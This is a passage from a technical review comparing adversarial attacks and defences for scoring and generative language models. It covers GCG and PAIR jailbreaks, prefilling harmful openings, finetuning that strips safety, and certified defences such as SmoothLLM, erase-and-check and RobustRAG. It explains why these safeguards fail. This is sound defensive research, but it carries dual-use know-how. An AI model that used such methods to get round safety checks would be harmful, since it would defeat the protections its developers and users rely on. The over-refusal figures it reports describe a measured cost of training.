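With the new objective, an attack on a generative model resembles an attack on a scoring model, because both search for an input that raises a scorer's output. But the judge gives a coarser signal than a reranker. Geisler and colleagues found that the judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so for GCG they also judged the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each response to detect partial progress.

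### How much of the output an attacker can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many input tokens an attacker needs to control to dictate each output token. The model was Pythia-70M, a small text generator without safety training. The prompt was 40 random tokens, and the required output was one, two or four random tokens. The attack replaced prompt tokens one at a time from the start, trying all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position. The table shows how many tokens it had to replace to succeed half the time.

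| Output tokens to dictate | Input tokens needed | Output tokens per input token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 0.120 |

Fort's combined estimate is 0.12 output tokens per input token, or about eight input tokens for each output token.

The ratio of output tokens to attacker-controlled tokens can't exceed 1 for arbitrary targets, because there are too few possible inputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens (about 50,000), an attacker who controls a tokens has V^a possible inputs, while there are V^t possible outputs of t tokens. Greedy decoding gives one output per input, so if t is larger than a, most outputs can't be produced.

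Fort also let the attacker change the vectors inside the network directly instead of choosing tokens. By controlling the vector for a single input token, the attacker could dictate about 24 output tokens on the same model, and between 27 and 128 on seven others. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, whereas a choice among 50,000 tokens provides only about 16. Relative to the number of bits available, the two attacks were fairly similar, since the attacker needed to control about 8 bits of input per bit of output with tokens and about 22 with vectors. This fits the results of Carlini and colleagues, whose image attacks succeeded where text attacks failed, because images enter these models as vectors.

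The eight-to-one ratio comes from only one small model and targets of at most four tokens. The search also never revised a token after choosing it, so a better search might need fewer input tokens.

Random targets are also much harder than the targets attackers normally choose. At eight input tokens per output token, forcing a 20-token opening would take about 160 input tokens. GCG added only 20 tokens and made its target opening more than 60% likely on Gemma. An agreeable opening is a natural reply to a request, so it is already far more probable than a random string. Fort says that initial experiments with natural text did not suggest a big difference, but gives no figures.

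An attacker also rarely needs one exact response. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 harmful phrasings had a probability of 0.00001. Selecting an event with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so one particular phrasing takes about 17 bits, while any of the 1,000 takes only about 7. A longer output is harder to dictate word for word, but not necessarily harder to make harmful.

Fort's account suggests why scoring models are easy targets, since an attacker controls a whole passage and needs to change only the result of a comparison. But the number of bits doesn't predict how much work an attack will take. Whether a rejected response outscores the chosen one is a single bit, and at Fort's ratio an attacker should need less than one token to control it. Tamber and colleagues' gradient-guided attack on their reward model needed dozens of swaps because the rejected response started with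 a much lower score.

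## How adversarial training differs between scoring and generation

Adversarial training follows the same outline for scoring and generative models, but the training signal differs. Developers only need to specify that an attack should not raise a scoring model's score, whereas they have to specify what a generative model should write in response to one. Most of the other differences follow from this.

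### One training step for a scoring model

Tamber and colleagues train their reranker on queries that each come with one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. If s⁺ is the relevant passage's score and s₁ to s₇ are the scores of the others, the ordinary loss is

L_rank = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₇)) ).

With one chosen and one rejected response, the formula reduces to the usual loss for a reward model.

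For adversarial training, they make an attacked copy d̃ of each passage d, with a single edit or one injected sentence. They then add a penalty, called a squared hinge, with an adjustable weight w:

L = L_rank + w · Σ max(0, s(q, d̃) − s(q, d))².

If the passage about trees scores −5.1 on the caffeine query and a token swap raises it to −4.1, the penalty is w. If the swap raises it to −3.1, the penalty is 4w. If the score falls or stays the same, there is no penalty.

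A reranker that gave every text the same score would never incur this penalty, but it would be useless. The ordinary loss prevents this because eight equal scores would give a loss of log 8, or about 2.08, compared with the reranker's loss of about 0.66 on held-out data.

For query injection, Tamber and colleagues insert the query into an irrelevant passage and penalise the model only if that passage outscores the relevant one. Inserting the query can therefore raise the irrelevant passage's score without penalty, as long as the score stays below the relevant passage's.

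Embedding-space training (PGD) uses no edited text. It adds a small random shift δ to the vectors E that represent the tokens, then takes one gradient step that makes the ranking loss as large as possible. If the result is further than a distance ε from the original vectors, the method moves it back to that distance. The training loss is

L_PGD = L_rank(E) + L_rank(E + δ).

A larger ε means stronger training. The shift applies to every token, including those in the query, which a real attacker usually can't change.

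None of these losses needs a definition of harm. For edits and injected sentences, the penalty doesn't need relevance labels either, because it compares the changed text only with the original. It does assume that the change has not improved the text, which is safer to assume for one typing error or one unrelated sentence than for a hundred swaps.

### One training step for a generative model

A chatbot's response to an attacked prompt has no original score to stay below, so the trainer has to supply text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a loss with three parts, which later methods adapted. In the version used by Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, it is

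L = −log p(y_safe | x̃) + log p(y_harm | x̃) − log p(y | x).

The first term, the "toward" loss, makes a safe response to the attacked prompt x̃ more likely. The second, the "away" loss, makes a chosen harmful response less likely. The last term uses ordinary prompts x with good responses y. Mazeika and colleagues found that models trained without it could end up refusing everything.

In adversarial training for generation, someone has to decide which requests are harmful, what the model should say in response and what it should avoid saying. Xhonneux and colleagues used "Sorry, I can't do that." as the safe response to every harmful request. They mixed in seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

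The toward loss, which raises the probability of a refusal, is the only part of the training objective that directly limits harmful responses nobody has listed. Probabilities add up to 1, so if a refusal has a probability of 0.99, all harmful responses together have at most 0.01. The away loss lowers the probability of one harmful response, but another can become more likely as a result. Neither effect is guaranteed for prompts unlike those in training.

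The away loss also has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found in early experiments that this loss tended to dominate training, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They added cut-offs beyond which the toward and away losses have almost no further effect.

Mazeika and colleagues used −log(1 − p) for the away loss, which can't fall below zero but gives little training signal once p is small. When p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, log p falls by 2.3 but −log(1 − p) falls by only 0.0009. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this loss and couldn't find a setting that made the model robust and kept it useful.

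The attack used during training also has a different objective. For a scoring model, PGD searches for the shift that most increases the ranking loss, the quantity the developer cares about. For a generative model, the attack searches for a change that makes one particular harmful text more likely. Training therefore has the same problem of fixed targets, because it covers only the changes that lead towards that text.

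### From added strings to shifted vectors

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, attacks the model with GCG during training. Running each attack from scratch would be far too slow, as one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on an A100 chip. Instead, they kept a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improved a few of them with five rounds of GCG at each training step. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

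GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B, and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the adversarial training alone. The trained model was more robust to every attack than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without R2D2, but the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another chatbot repeatedly rewrites the request.

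Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with small changes to the prompt's token vectors, found in ten gradient steps. Each attacked example took 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570. They estimate that full training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That estimate assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, so the actual reduction may be smaller, though still large.

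They also tested a preference loss, CAPO, which resembles DPO. It uses the quantity

h = log [p(y_safe | x̃) / p₀(y_safe | x)] − log [p(y_harm | x̃) / p₀(y_harm | x)],

where p₀ is the model before training. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so it is smallest when h equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the target is 2. The safe response should then be about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the harmful one, as it was before training without an attack. Going past the target increases the loss again, which may be why CAPO worked without any ordinary data.

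The table shows results for three of their models. The attack success rates come from 40 HarmBench requests. MT-Bench rates the quality of chat responses from 1 to 10. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered, out of 40 phrased like the harmful ones.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
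| Gemma 2B | Toward and away losses | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Toward and away losses | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Toward and away losses | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |

Training on shifted vectors also clearly protected against GCG, which changes real tokens. This protection depended on attacking the prompts during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the same preference loss without the attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and Phi-3-mini, or one request out of 40. The training protected much less reliably against PAIR, and the toward and away losses gave Phi-3-mini no protection against it.

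### Training on one attack or several

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines reworded requests with shifted vectors. In half of the training batches, it rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then shifts the vectors of the rewritten text. In the other half, it shifts the vectors of the original request. The loss has the same toward, away and ordinary parts.

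They also re-tested earlier methods on Zephyr 7B. Their main measure was the share of 40 requests for which at least one attack succeeded. The last column shows how many of 250 XSTest requests the model answered. These requests are harmless, but models may mistake them for harmful ones.

| Training attack | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
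| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Shifted vectors | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewording and shifts (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Generation models trained on only one attack, either GCG or rewording, resisted that attack but not the other. Combined training protected against the widest range of attacks. Scoring models show the same two patterns, although the attacks differ and nobody has matched the training budgets.

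The individual numbers are less dependable. Dékány and colleagues give MixAT's overall rate on Zephyr as 15% in their table and 12.5% in their text, a difference of one request. Their results for PAIR differ far more from those of Xhonneux and colleagues. Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests against the R2D2 model and 42.5% against the model trained on shifted vectors. Xhonneux and colleagues list 60% for R2D2 in their results table (40% in their text) and 10% for shifted vectors. Both teams used 40 HarmBench requests, but they reached opposite conclusions about which model is safer. PAIR uses a second chatbot to write the attacks, so its settings may explain much of the disagreement.

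MixAT also worked on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded for 7.5% of requests, compared with 82.5% after training on shifted vectors alone. But the model answered only 47.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 98.8%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.5 to 7.0. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered only about 40% of the harmless requests after MixAT. Dékány and colleagues describe the trade-off as better than that of earlier methods, and their measurements mostly support this, but a chatbot that refuses more than half of harmless requests would be frustrating to use.

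Generating attacks against the model as it trained also made adversarial training more effective. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance, using the model as it was before adversarial training, the overall attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 52.5% instead of 25%.

### Safety in the first few tokens

A generative model can look safe after training even though the training has changed only the start of its responses. If h is a harmful response and h₁ its first token, its probability is

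p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Adversarial training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. The model would then almost never start the response, but if something made it write that token, it would continue as it did before training. A scoring model outputs a single number, so it has no later tokens in which the old behaviour can remain.

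Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that ordinary safety training largely affects the first few tokens of a response. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training, and found that the token probabilities for harmful responses changed much more in the first few tokens than in later ones.

Starting each response with a refusal phrase is almost enough to make a model safe, even without safety training. Llama 2 7B without safety training responded harmfully to 68.6% of requests, but forcing each response to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. Developers who reward refusals can therefore get good test results by teaching the model little more than the opening phrase.

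Safety training can fail when someone else supplies the opening of the model's response. Given the first five tokens of a harmful response, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given 40 tokens, in 57.0%. The GCG attack exploits the same weakness by making the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request.

Further training can also remove this kind of safety quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six steps the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the first few tokens had changed most. When they limited how much token probabilities could change, particularly for the first five tokens, the final success rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

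To make safety training reach deeper, they trained the model to recover from a bad start. Each example had a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful response and a refusal r, with the loss

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k).

The value of k was zero in half of the cases and between 1 and 100 in the others. Training used 256 harmful examples, and the model was also trained to keep its original answers to ordinary requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

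| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

A third attack varies the settings for random sampling. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the first set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. After the training, GCG was the most successful of the three. The training lowered the model's win rate against an older chatbot only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

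This work studied ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show that R2D2 or MixAT has the same flaw, but their losses allow it. The toward loss can train a refusal that begins with the same word each time, and the away loss can fall because the first token of the harmful text has become unlikely. Testing whether a hardened model still refuses after a harmful opening would show how far past the first tokens the training changed its behavior.

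*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used DPO in stages and reports that suppression of unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on its measure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful response. The model's internal state at that marker clearly showed that the text was harmful, so a model may be able to detect a harmful response well after it has stopped resisting it.

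### Does embedding-space training work better on chatbots?

In the experiments on scoring models, embedding-space training barely reduced the success rate of injected sentences (from 21.1% to 20.1% on the reranker), but researchers report that it protects chatbots against several families of attack. At first sight, the method seems to transfer better to generators than between attacks on a scorer.

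The results differ partly because the tests use different attacks. Sentence injection succeeds if it raises a passage's score even slightly, whereas the chatbot attacks have to make the model comply with a harmful request. Of the attacks on scoring models, gradient-guided swaps are the most similar to GCG. Embedding-space training helped a little against them, raising the average number of steps against the reranker from 61.8 to 76.2, but the swaps still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

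The gap remains large even for this pair, since GCG's success rate on Gemma fell from 70% to 5%. The number of gradient steps in training probably doesn't explain the gap. Tamber and colleagues used one step and Xhonneux and colleagues normally used ten, but a one-step version of CAPO worked about as well on Gemma.

A more likely reason is that GCG aims at a fixed opening phrase. The away loss lowers the probability of harmful texts like the ones GCG tries to produce, so training can block GCG without making every harmful response unlikely. Similarly, circuit breakers looked much weaker once Geisler and colleagues gave GCG a better objective. An attack on a reranker doesn't aim at a fixed phrase, so it doesn't have this limitation.

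Unlike a scoring model, a chatbot can refuse requests, and refusing more often protects it against every attack at once. After training on shifted vectors, Zephyr answered only about half of the harmless XSTest requests, so some of its apparent robustness probably comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious. Refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the trained Gemma still answered all 40 harmless requests in its test, though XSTest is a harder test of whether a model refuses too much.

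The chatbot results also look less impressive under wider testing. Dékány and colleagues found at least one successful attack for 70% of requests on Zephyr after embedding-space training, and for 82.5% to 92.5% on three other models. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They argue that the training prompts cover too little of what people might write, so they generate more varied ones with a text diffusion model. They report substantially higher robustness from combining these prompts with embedding-space training.

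The apparent difference between the two kinds of model comes at least partly from differences in how they were tested. In both, shifting the vectors slightly seems to protect best against changes close to the training examples, and less well against text with new content or style. A direct comparison would test a chatbot and a scoring model on the same injected sentences, which these studies did not do.

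### Why chatbots lose more usefulness

Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training usually left their scoring models' performance unchanged or slightly improved. Embedding-space training, for example, raised the retriever's average score from 57.0 to 58.1. Chatbots, however, often got worse after adversarial training. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51 after embedding-space training.

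Part of the reason is that a scoring model's ordinary and adversarial losses both train it to rank relevant text above irrelevant text, often on the same examples. A chatbot, by contrast, is trained to refuse by the toward loss and to answer by the ordinary data. It has to learn which requests to refuse, and a small set of harmful requests contains many misleading cues about which those are.

The R2D2 model learned partly to recognise the style of its training requests, which were mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused "Tell me a story" but told one when they asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request it had otherwise refused. In their test of harmless commands, it answered only 42.5%. The training had made the model less useful without making it reliably safer.

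The choice of test can hide this damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 61.7 and Zephyr without adversarial training scored 60.3. But researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Xhonneux and colleagues included the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while the original Zephyr refused none.

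Another multiple-choice test, ARC, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. This uses the chatbot as a scoring model, so it can't refuse. After adversarial training with MixAT, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 57.8 to 60.8 on the harder half of ARC. In the same study, it got worse as a chatbot, with its MT-Bench score falling from 8.5 to 6.2 and the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered falling from 99.2% to 40.4%. Other models lost points on ARC too, so adversarial training doesn't always raise scoring results, but the Qwen results show how much the comparison depends on which output researchers measure.

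Extra training may also do damage, even without attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained their scoring models on the same data with and without the adversarial part, so their comparison isolates its effect. The chatbots had already been fully trained and were then trained further on different data. Phi-3-mini lost 4.1 points on MMLU after preference training without attacks, but only 2.2 points when the training included them. For Gemma, the attacks did seem to cause the damage, because its score on the harder half of ARC rose by 10.7 points without them and fell by 4.4 with them.

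Adversarial training may also make scoring models unfairly penalize good passages that look manipulated, such as a page of frequently asked questions that repeats the user's query. A test like XSTest for rerankers would include these. Average ranking scores would reveal the penalties only if the test collections contained enough such passages.

### Combining the two methods

Tamber and colleagues' untested proposal is to train chatbots against their wider range of attacks, using a preference-style loss. They did not write out a formula, but CAPO's loss would fit with little change. The variable x̃ would stand for a prompt with string edits, token swaps or injected text, instead of the prompt with shifted vectors that CAPO uses.

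A version closer to the scorer's hinge is also possible. Let

m(x) = log p(y_safe | x) − log p(y_harm | x)

be the lead of the safe response over the harmful one. The penalty would be max(0, m(x) − m(x̃))², which is zero unless the attack shrinks that lead. It treats the generative model as a scorer of two fixed responses, so developers could check it as easily as a ranking.

But the penalty only keeps the lead from shrinking, so it wouldn't help a model that already preferred the harmful response before the attack. It also doesn't apply to responses outside the pair, so, as with DPO, both probabilities could fall while a third, harmful response became more likely. And because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the model could maintain the lead through the first few tokens alone. Adding the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues might help with this last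 problem.

Developers would still need to collect safe and unsafe responses, though for some purposes they could instead use the preference data that reward models are trained on. Whatever the subject, adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt shouldn't make the worse response more likely relative to the better one. Training a chatbot to meet this condition might make it more consistent but wouldn't teach it which requests to refuse.

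MixAT combines two types of attack in one generative loss, but it doesn't use string edits or injected sentences. Its results are a reason to expect that more variety would help. Researchers have begun to train chatbots against prompt injection, which is closer to the injections that Tamber and colleagues studied. *SecPO* (2026) uses adversarial training for this purpose, and *LocalAlign* (2026) generates adversarial examples for preference-style safety training. Prompt injection would be a good first test of the combined loss, because attack success is often easy to check and an assistant that refused everything would fail at the user's task.

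## Guarantees and test-time defences that depend on a fixed set of labels

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a stronger attack may still succeed against the trained model. Some other defences for classifiers come with a proof that no attack within stated limits, even one not yet invented, can change the label. Most of these proofs rely on the classifier choosing from a fixed list of labels, which a generative model doesn't do.

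### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing takes an existing classifier f, asks it to label many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to images. To make each copy, they add a random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most common label to a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. The winning label then stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

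R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If the winner has 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, R is about 1.28σ.

The proof works because the noisy copies of the original image and those of a slightly changed image overlap heavily, so the vote can't move far. For two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that a change of length d leaves the winner with a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the winner starts with 90%, a change of length σ leaves it with at least 61%, and a change of length 1.28σ could bring it down to 50%.

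The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it must be estimated from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, p_A is above roughly 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed radius shrinks to about 1.1σ.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, meaning that 49% of images had a correct label that no change shorter than 0.5 could alter. At a radius of 1.0, enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255, certified accuracy was 37%. Larger guarantees need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12%, and accuracy without any attack had fallen from 67% to 44%.

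### Swapping words at random

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, smooth a text classifier by replacing each input word with a random one from a pool of up to 100 related words. The attacker may replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a fixed table.

When the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the pool of random replacements changes too. If the old and new pools share 95 of their 100 words, the swap can move a label's vote share by at most five percentage points. For several words with overlaps q₁, q₂, …, the largest possible movement is

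q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · …

The label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2q, because the attacker might lower the label's share by q and raise the runner-up's by q. With three replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95, q is 0.14, so a lead of 0.29 is enough. With 20 such words, q is 0.64 and no lead is large enough. The method can still certify long reviews because words in a small group of synonyms all share the same pool, so their overlap is 1 and swapping them doesn't affect the vote.

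With BERT as the classifier, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews, meaning that the label was correct and no permitted swap could change it. Without the defence, BERT labelled 91% of reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. On Amazon reviews, their method certified only 24.92%, still well above the best earlier method's 14.00%.

These guarantees hold only for swaps in the table. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler against BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. SAFER raised accuracy under attack only from 6.32% to 7.58%. TextFooler chooses synonyms by its own rules, so many of its swaps probably fall outside SAFER's table. Even for a classifier, then, a guarantee may offer little protection against a slightly different attack.

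### Why free text has no majority

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 slightly altered copies of a question and gives 1,000 differently worded answers. A program that counts identical texts gives each answer one vote, even if they all mean the same thing, so p_A and p_B are both 0.001 and the guaranteed radius is zero.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of randomized smoothing that starts from a function that outputs 0 or 1. A choice between several labels fits this form, since each label is either returned or not. Cohen and colleagues also point to later results for functions that return any number between 0 and 1, so a scoring model with a bounded score could be smoothed too. These results don't directly cover open-ended generation, because its output is text rather than a label or a number.

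The input is also a problem. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise is ill-defined for tokens, and argues that guarantees need a new formulation for models that write one token at a time. *CluCERT* (2025), which uses clustering to filter the altered copies, describes earlier smoothing methods for text as computationally intensive. SAFER shows that random word swaps can replace the noise, which at least partly solves the input problem. The free-text output is harder to handle, and researchers have tried several workarounds.

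### Voting on whether a response is acceptable

One solution is to reduce each response to a label. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the chatbot's responses. A judge labels each response as harmful or acceptable. The defence returns a harmful response if more than half are labelled harmful, and an acceptable one otherwise.

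If each altered copy has a probability α of producing an acceptable response, the probability that the defence works is

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it works only 37% of the time, slightly worse than using a single altered copy.

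To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker has appended a string to the request, and that this string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. The attacked prompts in their tests on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the appended string. Changing 10% of a prompt's characters alters 16, about nine of them in the string. If k is 5, almost every altered copy is safe, but if k is 20, the string always still works and the formula gives the defence a success probability of zero.

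This guarantee is much weaker than Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, which measures the vote on the actual input and assumes nothing about the classifier. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is fragile, which is much of what a defender would want to prove. Taken literally, the assumption is false whenever two very different strings of the same length both work as attacks, although random edits are unlikely to turn one into the other. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and support it with experiments on GCG strings.

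With random character swaps and more than six copies, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better. Against PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language that stays readable after a few typing errors, the success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

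Random character changes make the chatbot less accurate on ordinary questions. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the question lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some judges counted that reply as harmful, so the defence depends on the judge as well as the model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the meaning, and reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

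### Checking the prompt instead of the response

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify a filter that reads the prompt, so their guarantee doesn't involve generated text. The filter is a scoring model with two labels, harmful and safe. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, and so on up to d tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

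Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it. This holds however the attacker chose the tokens, and it requires no noise or voting. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without an attack, which was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a small trained classifier, DistilBERT. When DistilBERT checked only the full prompt, a GCG attack with 12 added tokens got every harmful request past it.

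The 100% comes from 120 test requests, so a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% is still plausible. DistilBERT had also trained on requests from the same collection and might do worse on others.

More checks create more chances of a false alarm, as with repeated sampling. With d = 20, the method makes 21 checks, but it accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened versions of safe prompts.

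The method also covers text inserted elsewhere, but takes much longer. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the filter has to check every possible way to remove them. For up to six scattered tokens, the average time per prompt with DistilBERT rose from 0.01 seconds to 28 seconds.

The guarantee covers only the filter's label, not what the chatbot writes. It doesn't apply if the filter misses the original request, for example because the request is in the past tense or another language. A prompt that seems harmless can also lead to a harmful response. Erase-and-check therefore protects a generative model by putting a robust scoring model in front of it, but doesn't make the generative model itself more robust.

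### Combining answers from separate passages

Many AI assistants retrieve web pages before they answer a question, and an attacker may control one of those pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One malicious passage can therefore corrupt only one of the separate answers.

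For multiple-choice questions, the defence by Xiang and colleagues takes a majority vote. If nine honest passages give one option seven votes and another two, a tenth passage can't change the winner. A simple vote fails for open questions because it counts "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, so they offer two alternatives.

The first counts keywords. Suppose a keyword has to appear in at least two answers to be kept. Any word in two or more honest answers is then kept. A word in no honest answer is always left out, because the attacker can add only one to its count. The attacker can therefore only decide whether to keep words that appear in exactly one honest answer. To certify a question, the researchers try every combination of these words, have the model write a final answer from each resulting list, and record the worst answer. If there are more than 15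 such words, they count the question as not certified.

The second alternative combines the answers token by token. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the method adds up the probabilities. One malicious passage can reduce the leading token's advantage by at most 1. If honest passages give "Everest" a total of 7.2 and the next token 1.1, the attacker can't change the choice. When the lead is too small, the method can use the token the model would have chosen without any passages. This turns writing into a series of classifications, with the vocabulary as the fixed set of labels. It needs greedy decoding, and the guarantee fails if the attacker can choose the token freely at even one step.

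The table shows results for Mistral 7B with ten passages, one of them malicious. A question counts towards certified accuracy only if no malicious passage could make the answer wrong.

| Task | Combination method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Token by token | 62% | 37% |
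| Natural Questions, short answer | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | Token by token | 62% | 29% |

The RealtimeQA results come close to a direct test of whether the guarantee transfers. Guaranteed accuracy is 10 percentage points below accuracy without an attack when the model chooses from a fixed list of options, and 33 points below when it gives short open answers with the keyword method. Part of the larger gap may arise because the proof underestimates the model's worst-case accuracy. Under two real attacks on the short-answer version, accuracy with keywords stayed at 72%, so the true worst case lies between the guaranteed 38% and 72%. Each dataset had only 100 questions.

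The researchers also certified short biographies, which a judge model scored from 0 to 100. The best certified average for Mistral was 51.2, compared with 63.4 without an attack. This guarantee applies to the judge's score, even if that score is inaccurate.

All these results assume that useful benign passages outnumber malicious ones. If the attacker controls five of the ten passages, certified accuracy falls to zero. RobustRAG also offers no protection when the user is the attacker, because it doesn't restrict the question.

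### Limiting the probability of each response

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) allow any prompt and limit the output instead, to keep a specialised chatbot, such as a medical assistant, on its subject. They use a second, much smaller language model G, trained only on text about that subject. G doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attacker can't influence the probability G(y) that it assigns to a given response y.

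The main model L proposes a response of N tokens. The method, VALID, accepts it only if

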